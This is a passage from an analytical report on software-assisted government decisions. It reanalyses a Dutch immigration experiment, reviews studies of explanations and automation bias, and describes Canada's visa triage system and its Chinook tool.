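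The totals also combine wrongful grants with wrongful refusals, so a department that considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful grant can't use them to work out which type of support would cause less harm. Participants who used the rules might have made fewer mistakes overall but more wrongful refusals.

### Did readability make the difference?

Participants could read the logic and input data behind the rule-based advice, but the machine learning advice came with a certainty figure instead. This figure could have helped them if it was lower when the advice was wrong, or misled them if it was not. The experiment had no group that received machine learning advice without the figure, or rule-based advice without showing the rules, so the effects of these features are impossible to separate.

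The two types of software also failed in different ways. A rule may fail because, for example, it requires a document that someone in the applicant's position cannot obtain, and a participant who reads the case may notice this quickly. A machine learning model may fail because two cases look alike in its training data but differ subtly, which is probably harder to spot. The researchers kept the number of errors equal, but the errors may not have been equally difficult to spot. If those in the rules' advice were easier to spot, participants would have scored better with the rules even if they had never opened the rules.

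The result is still some evidence for readable rules, because we would expect it if readability helped. But it supports the combination of rules, visible inputs and rule-like mistakes, so it does not show that an official would do better with a short, readable decision tree than with a more complicated model giving identical advice. It is also unclear whether the benefit would carry over to INDiGO's 65,000 rules, although an official might still read the few behind one recommendation.

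### What counted as experience

Experienced participants averaged 26.21 correct decisions, compared with 22.89 for the others, a larger gap than any between types of support. "Experienced" mostly meant having applied for a Dutch residence permit, which is why the researchers put international students in this group. Few participants had ever been officials, so the result doesn't show that experienced officials are better at spotting software errors. About a quarter of the students said they had worked in public administration, but that is a different kind of experience from applying for a permit.

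Having applied for a permit could well help someone understand the procedure. International students may also differ from the others in age, education or motivation, any of which might affect their scores.

Janssen and colleagues conclude that understanding the decisions, combined with experience, matters most for making correct decisions with software. Their data show that each helps, but there is no sign that they reinforce each other. If they did, experience should have helped more when participants could read the rules. Instead, the experienced group's advantage was smaller with rules (2.94 points) than with machine learning (3.04) or without software (4.00), though these differences are well within what chance could produce. Experienced participants without software also scored slightly higher (25.20) than inexperienced participants with rules (24.33).

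### Checking the statistics

The researchers used analysis of variance, which divides the variation between groups by the variation among people inside each group. The result is called F, and a large F means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences between groups. In a design like this one, the divisor should normally be the variation within groups, which was 8.33. For the two main results, however, the published F values are based on a divisor of 1.18, the figure for the interaction between experience and type of support. That divisor would make sense if the types of support were a random sample from many possible types, but the researchers chose these three deliberately.

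The right-hand column of the table contains own calculations from the published figures, and does not appear in the paper.

| Comparison | Published F | F using the within-group figure |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 421.42 | 59.6 |
| Type of support | 86.42 | 12.2 |
| Interaction between the two | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Surprisingly, the correction makes the main results more convincing, even though the values of F are much smaller. The within-group figure draws on many more observations than the interaction figure does, so a smaller F is enough to rule out chance. For type of support, the published p-value is 0.011. The corrected one is about 0.00001. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ.)

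Two minor figures also look wrong, though neither affects the main findings. The published averages imply an interaction sum of squares of about 10.4, but the paper reports 2.36. The higher value would raise the interaction's F to about 0.6, which is still far from significant. The paper also reports an overall variance of 11.67 for experienced participants, but its own data imply about 7.65.

The overall test shows only that the three types of support did not all produce the same score. By the same own calculations, treating every score as coming from a different person, the separate comparisons are:

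- rules against no software: a gap of 2.60, with t of about 4.9
- machine learning against no software: a gap of 1.45, with t of about 2.8
- rules against machine learning: a gap of 1.15, with t of about 2.2

Here t is the gap divided by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. The first two gaps are fairly secure. The third has a p-value of about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single comparison. Making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so the common Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.017. The third gap is not significant under that correction or under Tukey's, another standard one. It is significant under Holm's, which is less strict once the other comparisons have passed. The gap's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.2 cases out of 30, so the advantage of rules over machine learning could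 be substantial or close to nothing.

The number of participants is also unclear. The paper's summary of the design lists 30 people in each of six groups, 180 in total, but other passages suggest that the researchers stopped recruiting at 30 experienced and 30 inexperienced participants, and that each person received more than one type of support. If 60 people each produced three scores, the calculation should compare scores within each person. With a modest correlation of 0.3 between a person's scores, the t value for rules against machine learning would rise to about 2.6 and be significant after the Bonferroni correction. People might also have improved with practice, as some participants said they did. The individual scores would resolve most of these questions.

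### Which recommendations do the data support?

The advice to be cautious about replacing rules with machine learning has some support, with the reservations above, but it leaves out differences in accuracy. The researchers fixed both systems at 50% accuracy, so the experiment can't show which kind gives better advice in practice. If a machine learning system were right in 97% of cases and a rule system in 90%, the gain in accuracy could easily outweigh a small loss in officials' ability to find mistakes. The reverse could also be true, so a department would have to measure the accuracy of both on its own cases.

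Janssen and colleagues also recommend using software only for suitable decisions and handling exceptions manually. This is sensible advice, and Dobbelaar's account of INDiGO rests on much the same idea, but the experiment does little to support it. The paper does not report scores for exceptions separately, and participants did worst overall when they worked without software. The researchers also left out contested cases, which include many of the files a department would be most likely to send to an official. The experiment therefore does not show whether software helps or hinders someone assessing a disputed claim of persecution.

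The researchers argue for having more than one person decide because no participant caught every mistake by the software, although they also say that a small portion made every decision correctly. Their finding that no case was "dominated by incorrect decisions" is stronger support. If this means that most participants got each case right, a large enough panel voting by majority would have got all 30 right. A panel of three would do less well. If each member is right 86% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 95% of the time. Real errors would overlap, because everyone sees the same misleading recommendation, and three officials cost about three times as much as one. A department might use panels only for refusals, where a mistake does the most harm.

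The researchers advise training officials, but they did not test this advice, since nobody received training beyond the initial instructions. People who had applied for a permit scored higher, but that doesn't show what a training course would achieve. The researchers also suggest that a combination of different algorithms would probably work better than one, which they did not test either.

The citation database Scopus lists 48 works that cite Janssen and colleagues, but it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiment. Other experiments on explanations have had mixed results. A cleaner test of readability would give all participants the same recommendations and let only a randomly chosen half read the rules. It would recruit working officials, include wrong advice about as often as it occurs in practice, and report acceptance of wrong advice separately from rejection of correct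 advice.

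## Other experiments on explanations and wrong advice

The Dutch immigration experiment couldn't isolate the effect of seeing a model's logic. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test, and their result suggests the opposite effect. People who could see how a simple model worked were worse at correcting its large errors. Experiments with police officers and civil servants have instead mostly measured whether they trust software or defer to it.

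### A simple model with its workings visible

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment, such as its size, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also varied whether the model used two features or eight. They tested 3,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

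Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues believed that nobody can measure interpretability directly, so they measured three of its supposed benefits. They tested whether people could work out what the model would predict, how far people's own estimates differed from its predictions, and whether people noticed its errors. A price estimate is rarely just right or wrong, so they tested error detection on cases where the model's estimate was far off.

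People who saw a clear model with few features were better at working out its predictions. But the researchers did not find that people followed a clear model more closely or made more use of its good advice, and people who saw one were worse at correcting its sizable mistakes. Showing people the model's workings therefore lowered d, the share of wrong advice that people catch. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded people.

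The same thing could happen with a visa file. An official shown the income rule might confirm that £28,200 is below £29,000 and never notice that the payslips cover only eleven months.

A participant estimating apartment prices has no independent way of knowing how much an extra bathroom should add, so seeing its weight gives them little to object to. An official, however, knows the law or can look it up, and may see at once that a business rule omits the exemption for carer's benefits. Readable rules might therefore help officials find errors in the rules themselves, even if they distract from errors in the inputs. No experiment described here separates these two effects.

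### Police officers and advice they disagreed with

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested explanations on 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case they chose between two places to intercept the suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place most would choose by instinct. For the robbery, for example, this was the place near the highway, because such robbers usually flee in fast cars.

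The AI recommended the instinctive choice to some officers and the other place to the rest, with or without a one-sentence reason. The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages across 294 completed scenarios.

| Recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Against the officers' instinct | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with their instinct | 5.26 | 5.25 |

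Advice that agreed with officers' instincts raised their trust by about 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Giving a reason raised it by about 0.13 points (−0.13 to 0.40). Selten and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge matters far more than explanation. That may be right, but the interval for explanation includes an effect as large as the one estimated for agreement. They also write that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought. This is too strong, because officers rated their trust in advice that contradicted their instincts well above the midpoint of the scale.

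Neither location was objectively correct, so the experiment had no wrong advice to reject. An officer who ignored the AI may have been using good judgement or clinging to a habit. The researchers wrote the explanations as plausible arguments, for instance that suspects could not then escape into the neighbouring town, rather than as accounts of a model's calculations. Such arguments can persuade an officer, but they can't reveal errors such as the software using an outdated map.

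*Can Explainable AI Mitigate Decision-Making Errors Induced by Algorithms* (Selten, 2021), an earlier version of the study, includes a comparison group that received no recommendation, which the published article left out. In the burglary scenario, officers in this group split evenly between the two places, so they evidently had no shared instinct for the AI to contradict. In the stabbing scenario, only 8% of the comparison group chose the less instinctive place, and officers to whom the AI recommended it without an explanation chose it significantly more often. Selten reads this as a sign of automation bias. The groups had only roughly 25 officers each, and the advice had no significant effect on choices in the other two scenarios. Still, the stabbing result fits poorly with the published article's conclusion that AI does not overturn professional judgement.

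### Civil servants, algorithms and stereotypes

In three experiments reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), Dutch citizens and civil servants acted as a school board that could keep two of three new teachers. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score for her expected performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. They overruled the low score about nine times in ten, whether they thought it came from an algorithm or from human experts.

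In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was significant. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, 4.8% followed the algorithm and 8.6% followed the consultants (odds ratio 0.54, p = 0.006).

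Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define automation bias as following an algorithm more readily than a human expert, and they found none. Their experiments can't show whether it occurred under the narrower definition used here, which requires other information to show that the machine is wrong. The researchers told all participants that the score was 95% accurate. Anyone who believed this had a decent reason to follow it, and it is far from clear that the 90% who overruled it were right. The researchers also never varied how much participants knew about how the algorithm worked, so the results show how people treat an unexplained algorithm but not whether explaining it would help.

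The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The teacher with the lowest score had a common Moroccan surname for half the participants and a typical Dutch one for the other half. The table shows how often participants of Dutch descent dismissed that teacher.

| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
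|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources, citizens dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher more often, by 12.3% to 8.6%. This difference is significant in the one-sided test that the researchers had specified in advance (p = 0.042), but not in the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). Nearly all of the gap comes from people who thought human experts had produced the score. With the algorithm, the figures were 23 dismissals out of 216 against 22 out of 189, which is little evidence that citizens used an algorithm selectively. The difference between the two sources could also be chance (p = 0.147), so the results don't show that algorithms remove the problem either.

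Civil servants showed the reverse pattern, dismissing the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of fraud risk. A third of them mentioned the case when the researchers asked for an example of government algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made people more alert to discrimination. They also accept that civil servants on a panel linked to the government may have wanted to look unprejudiced, in which case their answers would be a poor guide to how they decide at work.

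The European Commission's Joint Research Centre came closer to testing whether people catch biased advice in an experiment reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI support. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less biased choices, although the participants' own biases still affected their decisions. For a visa department, this suggests that checking the software for bias before officials use it will do more than asking them to notice bias in individual files, where a discriminatory refusal may look just like an ordinary one.

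### Explanations and misplaced trust

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, argue that explanations can make people rely on wrong advice by making the software look competent. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The model that gave the advice was right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered its inputs until half of its advice was wrong. About half the participants also saw an explanation of how features of the car had moved the estimate up or down. Participants were not told how well they were doing.

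After seeing the AI's advice, which was right half the time, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one 0.995 times on average and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.600 times. Each person therefore lost about 0.4 correct answers out of 12. In the Dutch immigration experiment, advice of the same accuracy was associated with better scores, possibly because participants could check cases against the legislation, while people guessing car prices had little to check against.

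The effect of explanations is much less certain than the paper suggests. The correlation between receiving explanations and switching to a wrong answer was only 0.105, or roughly 0.3 extra harmful switches per person over 12 cars. With a p-value of about 0.14, this could easily be chance. The corresponding figure for helpful switches is below 0.1.

The evidence of harm depends on survey answers. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent to participants. Those who found it transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both ratings were associated with more harmful switches. After allowing for these two ratings, however, people who found the AI transparent made fewer harmful switches. Adding the paths through the two ratings to this direct one gives a modest positive association between perceived transparency and harmful switches (0.173,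 p = 0.015). The association with helpful switches was almost the same (0.174, p = 0.037), which suggests that people who found the AI transparent deferred to it more in general. Such deference would do less harm with software that was right more than half the time.

However, the experiment randomised only the explanations, and participants answered the survey after finishing the tasks. Someone who had followed the AI several times might have rated it as competent to justify having done so. The proposed chain from explanation to trust to error is plausible, but this experiment can't establish that trust came before the errors.

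### Do people and software do better together?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the usual benchmark for this question, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options. Combining the two tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to do harm when the AI alone was better. Whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference.

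This fits the override condition derived earlier, under which people reviewing accurate software must be very good at telling wrong advice from right. A department can't assume that adding an official to good software will improve decisions, or that adding an explanation will help if it doesn't. But it doesn't follow that a department should remove its officials whenever software scores higher. An average over many tasks is weak evidence about a task in which an official can telephone the applicant, and most experiments give the person and the software much the same information.

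### Why explanations might fail

Information overload is the suggestion with the most direct experimental support, because the apartment study varied only what people could see. If limited attention is the problem, a short note that one figure looks odd should help more than a complete account of the model, and departments could test this. However, Matschak and colleagues limited the number of features in their explanations to avoid overload and found no clear benefit from explaining, so brevity alone may not be enough.

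People may also treat an explanation as proof of competence without examining what it contains. Selten and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Van der Waa and colleagues, which found that explanations can persuade people to follow incorrect advice. They also cite work by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which explanations helped people spot algorithmic mistakes. The two findings are compatible, because an explanation gives people grounds to reject advice if it exposes an absurd reason, but makes wrong advice more convincing if the reason sounds sensible. For example, an explanation would give people grounds to reject a refusal based on the colour of the applicant's passport photograph. It would make a wrong refusal based on a short period of living together more convincing, even if the couple had a good reason for living apart.

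Officials may already have made up their minds. The police study suggests this, and so does *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), which analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When a score differed from their own view, they explained the difference away, for example by saying that the algorithm relied too much on historical data or lacked context, and they rarely changed their decisions. These objections may have been good ones, since the algorithm did lack context.

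Reviewers who rely on their prior judgement protect applicants only from software mistakes that they would not make themselves. Shared mistakes are more likely when the software was trained on past officials' decisions. If those officials were too suspicious of couples with a large age gap, the software will probably flag too many of these couples, and a reviewer who shares the suspicion will see nothing to correct. A clear explanation ("large age gap") could even make the reviewer more confident.

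Time pressure is probably important, but these experiments barely tested it. Heavy mental load is one of the main causes of automation bias, but Selten points out that a survey can't reproduce the strain on police who must act quickly when suspects flee. Participants in the car study worked at their own pace and took about 68 seconds per decision. An official with a daily target may have less time to read an explanation and more reason to accept the recommendation it supports.

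Familiarity could also matter. Automation bias is well documented in aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable systems every day, whereas participants in the experiments above encountered an unfamiliar system for a few minutes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials could defer more as they gain experience with software that is usually right, so the low rates of deference in their results may not last.

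### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before the software shows its own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 people, along with two other ways of slowing people down, which were delaying the advice and making them press a button to see it. People followed wrong advice less with these measures than with ordinary explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most, and the measures mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking.

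Having people give an answer before they see the advice does not fully protect them from wrong advice. The car study measured people's initial and final judgements, and harmful switches still outnumbered helpful ones. Committing first may also make people reject good advice. Someone who has already decided to refuse an application may defend that decision against a correct recommendation to grant it, much as the caseworkers explained away their risk scores.

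The obvious objection in an immigration service is that officials save no time if they decide every case before seeing the recommendation. The procedure could still make sense for recommended refusals or for a random sample of files. It would also let the department compare two independent judgements and investigate the cases where they differ.

Telling people how accurate the software is, or paying them to be right, may affect their decisions less than one would expect. In a study by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The participants did not significantly change their decisions in response to an algorithm, even when they received feedback about its high accuracy or an incentive to predict correctly.

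Matschak and colleagues propose three further safeguards, which they did not test: warnings that an explanation may be imprecise, reminders that the final decision belongs to the user, and a requirement to justify any switch to the software's answer. The last looks promising, but it makes officials who follow the software do the extra writing. Many organisations instead ask for reasons only when someone overrides the software, which makes agreeing with it easier. De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen say in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (2022) that judges in American courts, for example, may ignore a risk score but should justify doing so.

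### Readable models for auditors and appellants

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for white-box models. She argues that an explanation produced afterwards must sometimes be wrong about the black-box model, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes the common belief that white-box models are less accurate. She says a simple model often does as well when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and criminal record. Her example is a few rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose workings are secret.

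De Bruijn and colleagues assume the opposite, that more complex models are more accurate. Neither view can hold for every dataset. Rudin's view seems a reasonable starting point for most of the facts in a visa form, but less obviously so for scanned letters or photographs.

Their main objections are to explanation itself. Most people lack the expertise to judge whether a decision was fair, and the experts who explain it make disputable choices. Data and models change, so explanations go out of date. Several algorithms may contribute to one decision, and a general account of a system may not fit an individual case. Finally, some problems have no agreed answer, so the public can fully understand a decision and still reject it. Their example is the software that the UK used to sort visa applications by how much scrutiny each needed. Officials could explain roughly how it worked, but critics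 objected to the unequal treatment itself.

A white-box model avoids some of these objections, since nobody has to choose how to simplify it. Others apply to readable models too. An income rule can be clear and still use a misread figure, so a couple would need to see the inputs and where they came from. Clarity also won't persuade someone who thinks the £29,000 threshold is unjust, although they can at least see that their complaint should go to the people who set it.

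The two sides are partly talking about different readers. De Bruijn and colleagues define explainability by what the general public can understand, while the experiments above tested people making decisions with the software. The apartment model was the kind of simple, visible model that Rudin recommends, and seeing how it worked made its users worse at catching large errors. That is evidence against showing officials the full logic beside every recommendation, but not against using a readable model, because other people have reasons to read it and are better placed to do so.

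An auditor can spend a week on one rule, compare it with the statute and run thousands of past applications through it. If the rule omits an exemption, the auditor needs to find the mistake only once for the department to correct every affected case. An auditor with a list of the model's inputs can also see that nationality is used as a risk factor much more easily than any one official can from the few flagged files they receive. With a black box, auditors can still test how outcomes vary between groups, but they have to infer the cause.

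An appellant has only one case to study, is strongly motivated, and may know facts that are missing from the software and unknown to the official. A couple who see that the rule used an income figure a tenth of their real income will spot the error immediately. They need to understand only the rule that decided their case and the facts it used, not the whole system. A department that keeps its rules secret to deter fraud, as Canada's does, could still disclose the inputs and let an independent auditor read the rules.

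## Canada's visa system: automatic approvals, human refusals

Canada lets software approve part of a visitor visa application, but only an official can refuse one. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful grant. If the software doesn't approve that part, the applicant's treatment depends on officials, who often process these applications with another program, a spreadsheet tool called Chinook.

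### From application to decision

Visitors have to satisfy an official that they will leave Canada at the end of their stay. Officials have to predict this from evidence such as savings, a job to return to and family at home, because they cannot look it up as a caseworker would look up an income.

The software first applies rules that officials wrote. The department's Beijing office wrote the rules for applications from China, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, Meurrens Law's summary of papers released under access-to-information law. Bellissimo Law Group, another law firm, told Parliament that these rules send complex cases straight to officials. *Augmented Decision-making @ IRCC* (Laferrière and McPherson, 2019) reports that 38% of online applications from China never entered the model.

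The other 62% went through a decision tree that machine learning had built from past applications. The modelling program tried millions of combinations of facts about earlier applicants to find those that reliably went with approval or refusal. Each path through the tree is a rule that a person can read. An invented example is that applicants who have visited Canada before, have a permanent job and plan to stay under a month meet the eligibility test. Every application fits exactly one path, so two rules can't give it conflicting answers.

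Before the department uses these rules, lawyers look for conflicts with Canada's rights charter, policy experts compare the rules with federal guidance, officers check that they are relevant to the programme, and data analysts check that the groupings make sense. IRCC says that its staff control every update and that the system can't adopt new rules on its own. In 2019, however, Laferrière and McPherson described the pilot as a machine "automatically adjusting the factors" in response to data on non-compliant visitors. The department may have changed its practice since then, or the slide's wording may have been imprecise.

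The tree sorted applications into three tiers by complexity. In the China pilot, 40% of all online applications were low, 11% medium and 12% high. For the low tier, the software approved eligibility in bulk, without any official reviewing it. An official then checked admissibility and made the final decision. Officials fully assessed the medium and high tiers and the 38% of applications that had bypassed the model, about six in ten applications in total.

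Processing time for the low tier fell from 6 minutes 48 seconds to 52 seconds, which is the basis for the department's claim that routine files are 87% faster. This saves about 40 hours of officials' time per 1,000 online applications, if the other files take as long as before. Laferrière and McPherson do not state whether the 52 seconds includes the admissibility check and the final decision. If it does, an official has less than a minute to notice a mistaken approval by the software.

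### From two countries to all of them

The department introduced the system for online applications from China in April 2018 and from India that August. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, counts three triage systems operating by 2020, including those two. In January 2022 the department updated the China and India models and added another for applications from all other countries, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. All three models sort files and approve eligibility the same way.

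By that time, the system had helped process more than a million applications, according to an announcement by IRCC (2022). The announcement gave one example of a routine file, an application from someone Canada had approved to visit in the past ten years. The department had spent about $15 million over five years on advanced analytics of all kinds, mostly on salaries, hardware and software, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

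The approach is still spreading. In November 2025 the department published an impact assessment on the Open Government Portal for a similar tool that deals with study permit extensions.

### Where software issues the final approval

Two programmes automate more of the decision than visitor visas do. Since 2015, most travellers who don't need a visa have had to apply for an electronic travel authorization before flying to Canada, and software can approve the whole application. It could also fully approve some applications under a temporary emergency measure for Ukrainians. The table follows IRCC's list of tools that automate decisions.

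| Application | What the software can approve | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa from abroad | Eligibility | Officials and machine learning |
| Visitor record (a longer stay as a visitor) | Eligibility | Officials and machine learning |
| Partner already in Canada | Eligibility of both partners | Officials and machine learning |
| Partner abroad | Eligibility of both partners | Officials and machine learning |
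| Work permit extension or post-graduation permit | Eligibility | Officials only |
| International Experience Canada work permit | Eligibility | Officials only |
| Privately sponsored refugee | The sponsor's part | Officials only |
| Electronic travel authorization | The whole application | Officials only |
| Ukraine emergency measure | The whole application | Officials only |

In both programmes where software can make the final decision, people wrote all the rules. IRCC's list gives no reason for this. The department may trust machine learning less with final decisions, or these programmes' requirements may be easier to write down as rules. Rules written by officials aren't necessarily fairer than those produced by machine learning. An official who distrusts applicants from one city can write a readable rule that sends all of them to the slow queue.

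The department also uses a tool that sorts study permit applications using only officials' rules. Canada doesn't require an impact assessment for this tool because the tool only assigns files to officials and makes no decisions or recommendations.

### What the official assessments cover

Canadian departments assess the risks of an automated system by completing a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. IRCC's answers for visitor visas produced a rating of moderate impact. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read the completed assessment alongside a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, so readers learn little about how the system works.

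The peer review is older than much of the system. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the web page where the department published both documents, dates the review to 2018, so the reviewers can't have examined the model that the department added in 2022 for most of the world. IRCC also notes that the review does not cover everything in the 2019 federal directive.

The reviewers emphasised that the department had documented the work well and that others could easily reproduce it. They called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" and supported retraining the models every three months. They also considered how to deal with an imbalance in the data: refusals are relatively rare, so a model that approved everyone would agree with officials most of the time. One remedy is to leave out many approvals during training, so that the model has to learn what distinguishes the refusals.

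This remedy makes the model's confidence harder to interpret. Suppose officials approved 900 of 1,000 applicants, and the training data include only 100 of those approvals but all 100 refusals. If 90% of the training files on one path are approvals, the actual approval rate for that path is about 99%. A department has to correct for this before it decides which paths are safe enough for automatic approval.

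Das and colleagues report no accuracy rate from either document. A published rate would be useful, though it would probably measure only how often the software agrees with earlier officials. Das and colleagues also don't report how often officials reverse the software's approvals. The department says in the assessment that it logs these overrides, so it could presumably publish the figure.

The assessment describes a process for testing for bias, but the department keeps many of the supporting documents private. Das and colleagues found that it explicitly covers gender but does not substantially address nationality or financial means. This gap is significant in a visa system, especially one with separate models for China, India and all other countries.

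The reviewers also suggested trying more complex models, including neural networks. The department kept the decision tree, as Rudin would recommend, because it was easier to explain. Its readability helps the reviewers and the department's own analysts, but neither applicants nor the officials who decide their cases can see the rules.

According to the assessment, officials receive no information about the system's analysis. This should make it harder for a risk tier to influence them, but it also prevents them from noticing a bad rule. Officials can still infer whether the software approved an applicant's eligibility as routine, because they only have to assess eligibility themselves when it did not.

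Reviewers from Canada's foreign ministry raised this problem with a related tool, which uses officials' rules to approve eligibility for International Experience Canada work permits. They had no significant concerns about the tool overall, but warned in IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* that officials might check admissibility less strictly after an automatic approval. IRCC replied that staff would fully assess a random sample of applications twice a week, and that the user manual left out the tool's rules. It expected these measures also to reduce the risk that officials would refuse more of the applications the tool had not approved. Publishing refusal rates for comparable applications before and after the launch would show whether IRCC was right about refusals.

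### Is it safe to automate only approvals?

The system has almost no downside for applicants in the low tier. They get a faster answer, and a mistake by the software works in their favour. The department sends some automatic approvals for full human review, which should reveal some that were wrong. But this check covers only files the software approved, so it can't show how many applicants in the other tiers officials wrongly refuse.

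Access to the low tier can be unfair even though the software refuses nobody. Suppose 97% of applicants from each of two countries qualify. Officials have approved 97% of applicants from the first country but only 85% from the second, because they are too suspicious of applicants from the second. If the software may approve only applicants from groups with a past approval rate of at least 95%, it will approve everyone from the first country and nobody from the second. Officials continue to approve 85% of applicants from the second country, so the gap in approval rates grows from 12 points to 15. Those applicants now also wait longer.

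Real models use many facts besides nationality, and reviewers might catch a rule this crude. But a model can produce the same pattern by using a fact that looks harmless. For example, an earlier visit to Canada is good evidence that someone will go home again, yet people from countries with high refusal rates have had fewer chances to visit.

There is evidence that some of the department's past decisions were unfair. In *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Jagannathan describes a 2022 parliamentary inquiry into study permits for French-speaking African applicants, whose approval rate had fallen as low as 27%. The committee concluded that racial bias was a factor. Officials made those refusals, and they concerned a different type of application, but a model learns whom to approve from this kind of record. Jagannathan reports that no comparable independent review has examined outcomes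 under the newer triage system.

Retraining can preserve such a pattern. If the department counts automatic approvals as ordinary approvals when it retrains a model, the favoured groups will appear to have almost perfect approval records, partly because the earlier model approved them. The random full reviews could provide better data. Records of visitors who overstayed would also help, but they exist only for people Canada admitted.

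The sorting also leaves officials with weaker files on average. Suppose 850 of 1,000 applicants qualify, and software approves 400, of whom 392 qualify. Only 458 of the remaining 600 qualify, so officials who decide every case correctly will refuse about 24% of the files they assess instead of 15%. A higher refusal rate alone would therefore not show that officials had become harsher. But officials who read weaker files all day may come to expect weakness. The department rightly trains them not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse, but training may not be enough to counter that expectation.

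A good argument for the system is that it gives officials more time for difficult cases. In the China pilot, the time saved would have allowed almost four extra minutes for each remaining application. But applicants may not have received all of that time. Laferrière and McPherson presented the savings as "lower HR costs per file", which suggests that the department meant to keep at least some of them. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer whom Jagannathan interviewed, points to internal figures suggesting that officials spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. If 40% of those took 52 seconds, the rest would average less than 2 minutes 45 seconds. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different years and types of application, but it doesn't suggest that officials have long to study a difficult file.

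Delay is the other harm that a ban on automatic refusals can't prevent. In the posts that Das and colleagues analysed, applicants wrote about weddings, job offers and parents who hoped to arrive before a grandchild was born. For someone travelling to a wedding, a visa that arrives afterwards is about as useless as a refusal. The department's assessment nevertheless rates the software's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only sorts and approves applications.

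The sorting may shorten the wait for everyone, since officials have fewer routine files to assess. It may also speed up the routine queue while barely changing the other. Waiting times for each tier before and after 2022 would help to distinguish these possibilities, especially if the department also reported changes in staffing and demand.

### Chinook and the human refusal

The protection against automatic refusals depends on how well officials review the applications they refuse. Since 2018 many of these officials have used Chinook, a tool the department built in Microsoft Excel. It takes information from the case management system and displays many applications on one screen, so officials can compare them and complete administrative steps in batches. The department says Chinook uses no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions.

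IRCC also states in its list of tools that Chinook uses no rules. That is hard to reconcile with a departmental affidavit, summarised by Meurrens Law, according to which officials can create "risk indicators" and "local word flags" in Chinook to identify applications of concern or priority. A word flag is a very simple rule that marks any application containing a particular word. Although a person chose the word, an official who sees the mark may still read the application with more suspicion.

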